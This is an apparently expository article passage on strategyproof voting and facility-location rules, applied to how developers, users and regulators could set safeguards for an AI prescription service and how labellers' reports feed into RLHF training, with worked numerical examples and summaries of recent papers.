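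The benefit of random axes also shrinks as the designer gives more weight to large losses. Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, calculates the ratio for the loss measure with an adjustable power *p* that Feigenbaum and colleagues used on a line. The ratio rises from 4/π at *p* = 1 to √2 at *p* = 2, where the rule no longer improves on fixed axes. Song also notes that the guarantee holds only on average and doesn't limit how much the outcome varies between draws. Nobody yet knows the best ratio that a strategyproof lottery can achieve for total distance in the plane. Barak shows only that a lottery that chooses among the packages the parties report can't achieve a ratio below 4/π.

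For maximum cost, adopting one fixed party's package still guarantees a ratio of 2, by the same argument as on a line. Barak notes that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio.

### Trades between parties

With one setting, no coalition can manipulate the median so that all its members gain, but with two settings the parties can trade without exchanging money. In the example, the users' report determines the review share and the developer's report determines the coverage. The developer wants less review and the users want more coverage. If the users report (20, 90) and the developer reports (10, 70), the outcome moves from (30, 60) to (20, 70). The developer's distance falls from 20 to 14.1 and the users' from 30 to 22.4, while the regulator's rises from 64.0 to 78.1.

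The trade requires trust. If the developer keeps its side but the users report honestly, the outcome is (30, 70), which is worse for the developer than no deal. Each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, because reporting honestly is always a best reply. But a developer and its largest customers may have a contract or expect to deal with each other again, so the regulator can't assume such agreements will fail.

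Changing the rule won't prevent these trades. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2018) proves that when parties measure loss by straight-line distance in two or more dimensions, the only deterministic group strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships.

### Unsafe combinations

The coordinate-wise median handles each setting separately, so it can return an unsafe combination of values that are each acceptable in other combinations. Suppose a service that covers more than half of all conditions is safe only if physicians review at least half of its prescriptions. Covering 60% of conditions with 30% of prescriptions reviewed is then unsafe, even though 30% review is fine for a narrow service and 60% coverage is fine with heavy review.

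With three settings, the median can be unsafe even if every party asks for a safe package. For example, a service might have three possible safeguards: a physician's review, a pharmacist's check and a follow-up call. Each of three parties wants a different one applied to every patient and doesn't want the other two. The reports are (100, 0, 0), (0, 100, 0) and (0, 0, 100), so the median for each setting is 0 and the service has no safeguards. Every party would rather apply each safeguard to a third of the patients, because that is 81.6 points from the package it asked for, while the median is 100 points away.

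This cannot happen with two settings and an odd number of parties. As Gravin and Jia note, the coordinate-wise median is then always Pareto efficient, so it lies inside the smallest polygon containing all the peaks. If every party wants a safe package, and any blend of safe packages is also safe, the median must be safe too. But under the half-and-half threshold above, a blend of safe packages can be unsafe. The midpoint of (20, 50) and (50, 90) is (35, 70), which is unsafe although both originals are safe.

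The designer could move an unsafe outcome to the nearest safe package, but this would make the rule manipulable. If everyone reported honestly, the median of (30, 60) would be moved to (30, 50), which is 40 points from the users' peak. If the users instead reported (45, 90), the median would be (45, 60) and would be moved to (50, 60), which is 36.1 points from their peak. It is better to settle which packages are safe first and then let the parties choose among them.

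### Choosing from a fixed list

Suppose a panel of experts clears three packages: (20, 30), (50, 60) and (80, 90). Because they lie on a straight line, moving along the list brings a party closer to its peak and then takes it further away. The parties therefore have single-peaked preferences over the list, and the designer can choose the median of their favourites. The developer's favourite is (20, 30), while the users and the regulator both prefer (50, 60), so the median is (50, 60). Its total distance of 126.1 is well above the unrestricted minimum of 112.4, but the package that achieves that minimum was unsafe.

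A short list can also make a strategyproof rule less efficient, even compared with the best option on the list. In *On Voting and Facility Location*, Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015) prove that with a fixed list of options on a line, the best a deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee is a total cost at most 3 times that of the best listed option, and that the median achieves this.

No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a total distance below three times the minimum. Suppose the law allows only no advance review (0) or full review (100), and two parties prefer different options. A strategyproof rule can respond only to which option each party prefers. If it also responded to how close a party's peak was to that option, the party could report whichever peak got its favourite chosen. Suppose the rule picks no review. If the peaks are 49 and 100, their total distance from the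 chosen option is 149, but it would have been 51 under full review. If the rule picks full review instead, peaks of 0 and 51 give the same two totals. Moving the peak at 49 or 51 closer to 50 brings the ratio between the totals as close to 3 as we like.

A lottery reduces the ratio to 2, which Feldman and colleagues prove is the best possible. Their "spike" rule orders the parties' votes and draws one, with votes near the middle more likely to win. In the example with two parties, each option wins half the time and the expected cost is 100, or 1.96 times the minimum.

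Both the median and the spike rule need only each party's vote for its favourite option. Feldman and colleagues show that on a line, strategyproof rules that use parties' exact peaks can't guarantee a better ratio. A developer could therefore vote without revealing exactly how much review it would accept.

Cleared packages won't always lie on a line. Random dictatorship, which draws one party at random and adopts its favourite option, still keeps the expected total distance from the parties to the chosen option to at most three times the minimum. The drawn party is at least as close to its favourite as to the best option overall. Any other party's distance to that favourite is therefore at most its own distance to the best option plus twice the drawn party's distance to the best option. Averaging this bound over the draws and summing it over the parties gives the factor of three.

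The list also makes maximum cost harder to control, raising the ratio from 2 to 3. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2020) shows that always choosing the option closest to the lowest report has a ratio of 3. According to *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (2026), no deterministic strategyproof rule does better, even on a line.

### Offering more than one version

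The parties may not need to agree on a single version of the service. If the developer offers two, each user can choose the one that suits them better. Facility-location theory models this as placing two facilities and measures each party's loss by its distance to the nearer one.

If review is the only thing to decide and the peaks are 10, 30 and 80, the simplest rule offers two versions, one at the lowest report (10) and one at the highest (80). Only the users are then away from their peak, by 20 from the 10% version, so the total distance is 20, compared with 70 for the best single version. With three parties, this rule always minimises the total distance.

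The rule of two extremes does much worse in a large group. Suppose one party wants 0, 98 want 10 and one wants 100. The rule offers versions at 0 and 100, for a total distance of 980 between the parties' preferences and their nearest versions. Versions at 10 and 100 would reduce that total to 10. Fotakis and Tzamos (2012) prove in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* that the best ratio for deterministic strategyproof rules on a line is exactly *n* − 2, where *n* is the number of parties. They also show that the rule of two extremes is the only deterministic strategyproof rule that treats the parties alike and has any limit on its ratio. If each version has several settings, there may be no limit.

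Lotteries avoid this problem. In 2010, Lu, Sun, Wang and Zhu proposed one that draws a party at random and places the first version at its report. It then draws a second party, with probability proportional to its distance from the first, and places the second version at that party's report. The ratio is 4 for any number of parties or settings. In the example with 100 parties, the expected cost is 19.6 instead of 980. With the three original peaks it is 25.1, worse than the 20 from the simple rule. As with the lottery for maximum cost, the protection against lying holds only on average, before the draw.

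In *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*, Ma and Peng (August 2026) reduced the ratio from 4 to 11/3 for any number of settings. They combined the older lottery with one that draws both parties together, making distant pairs more likely. The two lotteries do badly in different situations, so a mixture has a better worst case than either alone. They proved that no strategyproof lottery can have a ratio below about 1.21, which leaves a wide gap below 11/3.

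Three versions are much harder. Fotakis and Tzamos showed that with three or more versions, every deterministic strategyproof rule that treats the parties alike has an unbounded ratio, even on a line with just one more party than versions. It was not known whether a lottery could guarantee a ratio that didn't grow with the number of parties until *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) presented one with a ratio of 8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discovered the lottery and proved the results, which the three researchers then checked.

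That lottery draws one party at random and then two more, favouring sets of reports that are well spread out. Jia (2026) lowers the ratio to 6 in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* by drawing all three reports together, with probability proportional to the product of the gaps between them. Suppose a fourth party wants 50% review, so that the peaks are 10, 30, 50 and 80. The set 10, 50 and 80 has gaps of 40 and 30, so its weight is 1,200. The set 10, 30 and 50 has a weight of 400, so Jia's lottery is three times as likely to pick the first set. The lottery's expected total cost is 21.25, against a minimum of 20.

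Both lotteries can be manipulated when there are four or more versions. Chan and colleagues describe an older strategyproof lottery that works for any number of versions, but its approximation ratio for total cost is *n*, the number of parties, so the guarantee weakens as more parties take part.

These results assume that a party cares only about the version closest to its peak. That makes sense for a patient choosing a service, but much less for a regulator. With versions at 10 and 80, the regulator's loss in the model is zero, as if it had no interest in the patients using the lightly reviewed version. If its loss were the sum of its distances from both versions, that loss would be 70, compared with 50 under a single version at 30.

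*Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) studies a model that fits regulators better. The designer places two different facilities, such as a hospital version and a home version of the service, at different points on a fixed list. Each party cares about one or both, and everyone knows which. A regulator might care about both and add up its distances from them, while home users count only their distance from the home version. On a line, the best ratio for total distance is 7 for deterministic rules and between 2.5 and 3 for lotteries that are strategyproof in every draw. When the options don't lie on a line, the deterministic ratio rises to 2*n* − 1, while a lottery can guarantee 4.

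## What happens when the reports are used to train the model?

A developer can change a review share or a coverage limit directly, but no single number controls much of an AI service's behaviour, such as how the prescription service words a warning or when it asks a patient another question. Developers shape this behaviour through training, where the parties report their preferences by judging the model's replies instead of naming a peak.

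### Training from human feedback

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. People called labellers see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to build a reward model, which gives every reply a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

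The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model. If *r* is the score, the probability that a labeller picks reply A over reply B is

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The developer chooses the scores that make the actual labels most likely.

When labellers disagree, a single set of scores has to favour some of them over others. If there are enough comparisons and the reward model can score each reply independently, its scores put the replies in the same order as the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks options by how often voters prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can end up using this rule without meaning to choose a voting rule.

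The Borda rule can be manipulated even when the median cannot. Suppose a patient asks the service to renew a prescription, and it can renew at once, ask one question first, pass the request to a physician, or refuse. The developer prefers these replies in that order. The users like the question best, then renewing, then the physician, then refusal. The regulator likes the physician best, then the question, then renewing, then refusal. All three have single-peaked preferences, and the median of their favourites is the question. Each party labels every pair of replies, so each reply appears in nine comparisons.

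| Reply | Wins with honest labels | Wins after the developer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Renew at once | 6 | 6 |
| Ask one question | 7 | 5 |
| Pass to a physician | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 2 |

The developer lies by ranking refusal first, the physician second and the question last in its labels. Its favourite reply then gets the highest score, although two of the three parties still prefer the question. On a line, the median would win a majority vote against any other outcome. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) confirms that reward models lack this guarantee, since they can score one reply above another that a majority prefers.

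### How one labeller can steer the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who care how the trained model behaves and label accordingly. In the paper's model, each reply has a list of features, and a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of them. An honest labeller picks between replies with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for their true weights, while a strategic labeller uses the probabilities for some other weights.

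They examine two methods that other researchers had designed for labellers who disagree. Both estimate each labeller's weights separately. Pessimistic Social Welfare then looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward, allowing for errors in the estimates, while MaxMin-RLHF looks for the behaviour that is best for the worst-off labeller. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

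A labeller can gain by misreporting under Pessimistic Social Welfare. In a small example, the two features are speed and caution. A balanced reply scores (½, ½) and a fast reply scores (¾, 0). One labeller cares only about speed, with weights (1, 0), and the other only about caution, with weights (0, 1). The balanced reply gives them a total reward of 1 and the fast reply gives ¾, so the method chooses the balanced one. If the first labeller pretends to dislike caution and reports (1, −1), the balanced reply's total falls to ½ while the fast reply's stays at ¾, so the method chooses the fast reply. The first labeller's true reward rises from ½ to ¾.

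The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the second labeller has weights (½, ½). With honest reports, the worse-off labeller gets ½ from the balanced reply and ⅜ from the fast one. After the lie, the balanced reply appears to give the first labeller nothing, so the method chooses the fast reply.

These lies resemble the regulator's exaggeration under the average, but they can do much more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeller claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The only reply with much of that feature gives the liar a tiny benefit and everyone else nothing. If features and weights have length at most 1, the liar can gain 0.01 while the others together lose 0.9999.

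### The 1/*k* bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no method can remove every reason to lie and also guarantee good behaviour for every set of preferences. With *k* labellers, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/*k* of the highest possible total reward, which is a third for three labellers and 0.1% for a thousand.

The proof turns any election with *k* voters and at least four candidates into a training problem. Each voter becomes a labeller, and each candidate becomes a possible reply with its own feature. A labeller's reward is 1 for their favourite reply, just under 1 for their second choice, and close to 0 for the rest, in descending order. Because every reply has its own feature, labellers can rank the replies in any order. A strategyproof training method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem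 leaves only two possibilities if the method doesn't use chance.

One possibility is a dictatorship. Suppose the dictator's favourite reply is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. With three labellers, the dictator's favourite gives a total reward of 1, while the second choice gives almost 3. The other possibility is a rule that can only choose between two fixed replies. If all the labellers agree that two other replies are best, the total reward is close to zero.

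Lotteries don't help. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that any strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to two fixed options. Such a mixture does badly when each labeller has a favourite that nobody else wants and they all share the same second choice. A dictatorship picks the dictator's favourite, for a total of about 1, although the shared second choice would give almost *k*. The two-option rules might pick the shared second choice, but with enough candidates for that role, at least one is very unlikely to be picked, and the example can use that one.

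Extra data can't improve the bound, because the labellers' weights are already known exactly in these cases. Some restriction on preferences is needed, just as the median on a line needs single-peaked preferences.

### A median of estimated weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues respond with a five-step method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's labels most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes other researchers' approach of paying labellers to be honest, but this method uses no payments.

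1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's comparisons alone.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the labels.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the coordinate-wise median. Repeat for every possible choice, which gives a set of medians.
4. Score each possible behaviour of the model by its lowest expected reward under any of those medians.
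5. Train the model towards the behaviour with the highest score.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the available behaviours can deliver any combination of average feature values within each feature's range, so that the achievable combinations fill a box. If speed and caution each range from −1 to 1, there must be a behaviour that averages 1 on both, another that averages 1 on speed and −1 on caution, and so on.

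When the set of possible behaviours is a box, the designer can set each feature without affecting the others. The best behaviour therefore maximises every feature with a positive weight and minimises every feature with a negative one, so only the signs of the weights matter. Suppose a labeller wants more caution. If the median weight on caution is already positive, the model is as cautious as it can be. If the median is negative, no positive report from this labeller can change its sign, however large, and a negative report would only keep it negative. With perfect estimates and an odd number of labellers, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature and is exactly strategyproof.

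Without a box, the size of the weights matters again. Suppose the service can give only the balanced reply (½, ½) or the fast reply (¾, 0), and three labellers have weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.8) and (2, 0.8). The median is (1, 0.8), so the balanced reply scores 0.9 and the fast reply 0.75. If the first labeller instead reports (2, 0), the median becomes (2, 0.8), the fast reply scores higher by 1.5 to 1.4, and that labeller's true reward rises from ½ to ¾. Speed and caution often conflict in a prescription service, so the box is a strong assumption.

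Real estimates also contain errors, which can flip the sign of a median that lies close to zero. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeller's gain from lying is very probably at most

κ√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the behaviours the model might end up with. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The comparisons have to cover all possible behaviours, and not only the best one, because the other labellers' reports could lead to any of them.

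The bound on lost welfare has two parts, of order √(*d*/*k*) and *k*√(*d*/*n*). The second part shrinks to zero only if *n*, the number of comparisons per labeller, grows faster than the square of *k*, the number of labellers. With a thousand labellers, each might need to make millions of comparisons, although the bound is an upper limit on the loss and the method may do better in practice.

The first part arises because the method uses the median weight, while total welfare depends on the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the two as close when there are many labellers. That is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. Suppose 70% of labellers have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 30% have a weight of 1. The average is 0.23, so total welfare is highest with as much of the feature as possible. The median is −0.1, so the method provides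 as little as possible, however many labellers take part.

### Alignment as choosing a point

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask how to combine them once each person has reported a set of weights. They treat a model's work as a long series of choices between two options. Let α be the difference between the two options' features and θ the model's parameters. The model picks the first option with probability σ(α·θ). They summarise everything the model does in one list of numbers, its impact:

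ψ(θ) = the average over all queries of α × (σ(α·θ) − ½).

The impact is how much more of each feature the model delivers than coin flips would. Suppose the prescription service faces two kinds of choice equally often. It can prescribe at once or first ask about allergies, and it can give a short or a long explanation. If promptness and brevity each count as one unit, a service that always prescribes at once and flips a coin to choose the length of the explanation has an impact of (¼, 0).

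A person's welfare is a weighted sum of the impact's components, using that person's own weights, although it depends on the model's parameters in a complicated way. The possible impacts form a convex set, so any blend of two possible impacts is also possible. In the example, they fill a square with corners at (±¼, ±¼). Each point inside the set corresponds to exactly one choice of model parameters, ignoring parameter changes that affect no query.

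Choosing an impact is like choosing a package of settings, except that a person's ideal is always on the edge of the set of possible impacts. Someone who values promptness wants as much of it as possible, whereas the regulator in the review example wanted 80%, not 100%.

### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the designer can get honest reports by turning them into votes. On each query, a person's weights imply a preference for one of the two options, and only that preference counts. A fixed formula turns the votes into a probability of choosing each option. An extra vote for an option must never make it less likely to be chosen, and an option that gets every vote must be chosen. The formula could be a majority vote, or it could make each option's probability proportional to its votes.

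A false report can only change some of a person's votes to the option they like less. Each such change either leaves them worse off or makes no difference. Their welfare is the average over the queries, so lying never helps them.

Choosing in proportion to votes is a random dictatorship, because the result is the same as drawing a person for each query and following that person's preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the designer can use a single model instead of running one model per person and picking between them by lot. The target is the average of people's ideal impacts, weighted by each person's probability of being drawn. This average lies in the convex set. If it is in the interior, exactly one choice of parameters produces it, and the designer can find those parameters by fitting the model to the vote shares. If it is on the edge, a single model can come as close to it as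 the designer likes.

With one kind of query and a 70–30 split, the resulting model gives the majority's answer 70% of the time. With many queries and few features, it may not match the vote share on every query, but it matches the average amount of each feature, so it gives everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery. Each person's probability of being drawn in the lottery must not depend on the reports.

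### What a random dictatorship can lose

A random dictatorship can waste almost all the welfare available. In the square example, suppose Ana's weights on promptness and brevity are (2.1, 0.9) and Ben's are (−1.9, −1.1). Ana wants a prompt prescription and a short explanation, and Ben wants the opposite of both. Drawing one of them at random for each query amounts to flipping coins, so their total welfare is 0. Prescribing at once with a long explanation would give Ana 0.3 and Ben −0.2, for a total of 0.1.

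Their weights consist of a large disagreement, (2, 1) against (−2, −1), and a small shared interest of (0.1, −0.1). The disagreement cancels out when the weights are added, so the best outcome depends only on the shared interest. But the disagreement determines which outcome each of them prefers, so neither would choose the one that serves the shared interest. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this construction to any set of drawing probabilities and any feasible set with at least two dimensions, and show that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total.

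This looks worse than the 1/*k* bound because the two results measure welfare differently. If no reward is negative, a random dictatorship with equal chances achieves at least 1/*k* of the best total reward, because each labeller gets its favourite reply with probability 1/*k*. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare against a coin flip, so one person's gain can cancel another's loss.

The loss was smaller on real preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues used choices people made in four earlier projects, fitted weights to each person, and calculated the share of the best total welfare that an equal-chance random dictatorship would lose.

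| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Replies from language models | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable crash | 41.8% | 41 points |

The language-model data covered 2,387 annotators, while the food data came from only 19 people involved with one charity. The loss was smaller where people agreed more. Some annotators of language-model replies were still worse off than under coin flips, and this also happened when the model maximised total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent this by setting a minimum for each person's welfare, but that lowered average welfare.

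The figures depend on the accuracy of the fitted weights. On choices left out of the fitting, the weights predicted 88% of the kidney decisions and 75% of the language-model ones, but only 60% of the crash decisions, where guessing would get 50%. The calculations also assume that people chose honestly. They estimate the loss from using a strategyproof method, but not how often people would lie under another one. In the first version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots, but would probably matter more as AI was used for more consequential decisions.

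### Is ordinary training strategyproof?

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that existing training methods are open to manipulation. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary training, which pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them, becomes strategyproof in a limiting case. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they concern different methods under different assumptions.

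| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Estimates each labeller's weights, then maximises the total or the minimum reward | Fits one model to all the labels |
| Preferences | Weighted sums of features | Weighted sums of features |
| Honest labels | Random, more consistent when the preference is stronger | In the limit, always the preferred option |
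| Deployed model | Gives the reply with the best estimated result | Chooses at random between two options |
| Queries | Training data must cover the possible behaviours | Same mix in training and deployment |

If the service only ever chooses between the balanced and fast replies, and both labellers always pick the one they prefer, pooled training gets one vote for each and the model gives each reply half the time. The labeller who cares about speed is already voting for the fast reply, so pretending to dislike caution achieves nothing. The same pretence worked under Pessimistic Social Welfare because that method adds up the strength of preferences. Ignoring strength lowers the expected total reward from 1 to 0.875.

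The limiting case also requires perfectly consistent labels, because labellers can exaggerate a preference unless they already pick the reply they prefer every time. Suppose a labeller supplies a third of the labels for one kind of query and slightly prefers the short reply, so it would honestly pick that reply 70% of the time. If it picks the short reply every time instead, the model will give that reply 10 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under these conditions exaggerating always helps the labeller, and that more exaggeration helps more.

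This kind of lying is fairly harmless, because if everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the result is the random dictatorship the designer could have chosen openly. The average on a line behaves similarly, since full manipulation turns it into a median with phantoms.

The assumption about queries is harder to accept. In the prescription-renewal example, the developer lied by labelling refusal as better than asking a question. If the deployed service often had to choose between just those two replies, the lie would hurt the developer by causing more refusals. But the service can choose among all four replies, and the final stage of training pushes it towards those with the highest scores. The false labels therefore don't hurt the developer, because refusal still scores too low to matter. A language model also chooses among a vast number of replies, so the strategyproof limit is a poor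 guide to how labellers could influence it.

### What carries over from facility location

The median still gives some protection against lying when the reports are used to train the model. People gain nothing by exaggerating if the designer takes a vote on each query, or takes the median of the weights when the possible behaviours fill a box. With real labels the protection is only approximate, because the designer has to infer the votes or weights from limited data.

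The limits on how bad the outcome can be no longer hold in training. For example, the factor-of-three limit for a random dictatorship over a fixed list of packages assumes that each point of distance is equally bad for every party. In training, one labeller may care a hundred times as much as another about the same feature, and a rule that counts only votes can't take this into account.

Labellers can also gain by misreporting together, a problem that arises whenever the parties choose more than one setting. Suppose two labellers disagree on two queries, and each cares three times as much about one query as the other, but not the same one. Under a random dictatorship with equal chances, both gain if each votes the other's way on the query they care less about.

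A weighted sum of features can't represent moderate tastes, such as a regulator's preference for explanations of medium length, because it can only favour longer or shorter ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore add squared features, which let a preference peak in the middle. This improved predictions for the kidney decisions but made them worse for the food and crash decisions, where there was less data on each person. Voting on each query remains strategyproof with the extra features, but the median of weights loses its guarantee because length and its square can't vary independently, so the feature values can't fill a box.

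A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping a decision out of training. For example, the prescription service could refer a patient to a physician whenever its estimated chance of error exceeds a threshold. The parties could set that threshold with the median rule, and ordinary software could enforce it. If the parties' preferences over the threshold were single-peaked, honest reporting would be optimal without any assumptions about labels or features.

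## Do the parties have the preferences the model assumes?

The median rule makes honesty optimal only for parties like those in the model. The model assumes that each party has single-peaked preferences, that learning what the others know would not move its peak, that it accepts the outcome, and that it understands lying can't help. Any of these assumptions could fail for a prescription service, and some failures are easier to repair than others.

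### Two peaks

A developer might like two very different review shares and dislike everything between them. If physicians review 10% of prescriptions, the service is cheap to run. If they review 90%, it is in effect a drafting tool for physicians, who take responsibility for nearly everything it produces. At 50%, the developer pays for a large team of physicians and is still solely responsible for half the prescriptions. Suppose the developer's loss is the distance from the chosen share to the nearer of two peaks, 10% and 90%.

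Under the median, this developer must guess what the others will report. If they report 30 and 80, a report of 10 produces 30, which is 20 points from its nearer peak, while a report of 90 produces 80, only 10 points away. If they report 20 and 60, a report of 10 is better because it produces 20 instead of 60. No single report is best in both cases. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) compares median rules by how much a party without single-peaked preferences must know about the others to misreport safely.

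Double-peaked preferences occur in politics. *Facility Location with Double-peaked Preferences* (Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues, 2015) cites surveys from 1964 to 1970 about the Vietnam War, in which a considerable fraction of Americans ranked the status quo, keeping troops there while trying to end the war, below both complete withdrawal and a stronger stand. *Facility Location with Public Locations and Private Doubly-Peaked Costs* (Cole and Jangir, 2025) gives the example of parents who prefer either high spending on public schools, or low taxes and a private school, to anything in between.

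Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues propose a lottery for a symmetric version of the problem, in which every party has a point it dislikes and two peaks, *b* points below and above it. The rule takes the median of the disliked points and then moves *b* points up or down with equal probability. Suppose *b* is 20 and the disliked points are 20, 50 and 60. The outcome is then 30 or 70. The first party has peaks at 0 and 40, so its expected distance to the nearer peak is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. If it reports 60, the outcomes become 40 and 80, and its expected distance is (0 + 40) / 2, still 20. Both outcomes move together, so a party that gains on one loses at least as much on the other.

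The lottery's expected total cost exceeds the minimum by at most *b* per party. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues express this as a ratio of 1 + *b*/*c*, where *c* is the loss a party suffers even at its peak. They show that the lottery does at least as well as any deterministic strategyproof rule that treats the parties alike and moves its outcome whenever all the reports shift together. No such deterministic rule is group strategyproof if a coalition counts as successful when one member gains and none loses.

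The lottery requires every party to have two peaks with the same gap, so it doesn't apply when a developer has two peaks and a regulator has one. Cole and Jangir let the gaps differ. In their model, everyone knows each party's disliked point, but only the party itself knows the distance from that point to its peaks, which is at most *B*. Choosing the median of the known points, without using any reports, leaves the parties at most *B* worse off on average than the best location would. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee an average loss below *B*/24. If *B* is 40, the best guarantee such a rule can give is therefore between 1.7 and 40 points per party.

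A simpler fix is to narrow the scale before anyone reports. If the law capped advance review at 50%, the developer's second peak would be excluded. Its loss would rise steadily on either side of 10%, and the median would be strategyproof again. But whoever set the cap would already have chosen between a cheap service and a drafting tool, which is the decision the developer cares about most.

### Parties that want distance

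Some parties mainly want an AI system kept away from them. Suppose a hospital must choose the difficulty of the cases it gives an AI service, from 0 (routine) to 100 (complex), and each group of physicians wants those cases to be as unlike its own as possible. Researchers call this an obnoxious facility problem, after landfills and power plants. *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) describes the preferences as single-dipped, meaning that each party has one worst point and outcomes improve with distance from it.

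If three groups treat cases at 10, 30 and 80, the median rule puts the service at 30, where the second group doesn't want it. That group could move the service to 80 by reporting 100 instead of 30.

Chan, Lin and Wang (2025) explain in *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* that a deterministic strategyproof rule for this problem has at most two possible outcomes, so it has to give up compromise. When the others' reports are fixed, a party wants the reachable outcome furthest from its own position, which is always one end of the reachable set. The standard rule is a majority vote. If most groups treat cases in the lower half of the scale, the service goes to 100, and otherwise it goes to 0. Here it goes to 100, where the groups' distances add up to 180, compared with 120 at 0.

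The vote can yield as little as a third of the greatest possible total distance. With one group at 0 and another at 51, the vote is tied and the rule returns 0, for a total distance of 51, although 100 would give 149. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee more than a third of the greatest possible total, but a lottery between the two ends guarantees two thirds in expectation. In the example with three groups, the lottery picks 100 with probability 8/13.

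No deterministic strategyproof rule guarantees the worst-off party any distance from the service. If there were a group at each of the rule's two possible outcomes, the rule would always put the service where one of the groups is, even though any third point would be some distance from both.

Some parties in the hospital, such as an overworked clinic, may also want the service close. Chan and colleagues report that the best deterministic ratio is still 3 when both a party's position and its wish for closeness or distance are private. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for One-Dimensional Hybrid and Obnoxious Facility Location* (2014) gives a lottery with a ratio of 23/13, or about 1.77. If the positions are public, Chan and colleagues report that a strategyproof rule can achieve the best possible total. A hospital knows which cases each department treats, so it could take the positions from its records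 and ask only who wants the service nearby.

Outright opposition to AI is easier to handle on the review scale, because a group that wants a physician to check every prescription has an ordinary peak at 100. Only a party whose worst outcome lies between the scale's endpoints causes a problem for the model.

### Tastes and evidence

The regulator may want 80% because it has seen incident reports from other services and thinks errors are common. If the users saw those reports, they might want 60% instead of 30%. Economists call the parties' values interdependent when learning what the others know would change their peaks. The facility-location model assumes private values, meaning that the peaks would stay the same.

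Suppose the parties disagree only about the facts. All three want the review share that suits the service's true error rate, and 10, 30 and 80 are independent, equally reliable estimates of that share. If the errors in these estimates follow a bell curve, the best estimate is the average, 40. The median is 30, though all three would prefer 40 if they saw one another's estimates. The users would also regret their honesty, because reporting 40 would have made the median 40.

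Averaging the reports, by contrast, produces the outcome everyone wants when all the parties are honest, and no party gains by exaggerating if the others are honest. This reverses the earlier comparison, because the average's weakness came from conflicting tastes, which the parties here don't have.

The median loses information because it uses only the order of the outer reports. If the others have reported 10 and 30, the median is 30 whether the regulator reports 31 or 100. When errors are normally distributed, the median of three estimates has about 35% more variance than their average. The median can still be worth using, since it limits the damage if one party has misread its data. But neither rule gives extra weight to a party with better evidence.

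Other phantom rules can give parties a reason to misreport even when they share a goal. If the rule picks the highest report, a party's report matters only when the other estimates are lower, which suggests that its own is too high. The party therefore does better to report less than its estimate. In auctions, this problem is called the winner's curse.

Most real disagreements probably involve both evidence and taste. A regulator's 80 could be an estimate of 50 plus 30 points of extra caution, and the other parties couldn't tell from the number alone. To separate the two, the parties could share their evidence first and report their peaks afterwards. If they then agree on the facts, any remaining differences are matters of taste, which the median handles well. But a party that wants heavy review has a reason to present the most alarming cases, and the median's strategyproofness doesn't extend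 to how parties share evidence before they vote.

Independently checked data would reduce that problem. Utah's pilot relies on such data, since the share of cases physicians review falls only if the service agrees with them often enough. The parties could still disagree about how much agreement to require. That choice is closer to a matter of taste than the review share is, so a median would suit it better.

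### Reports and actions

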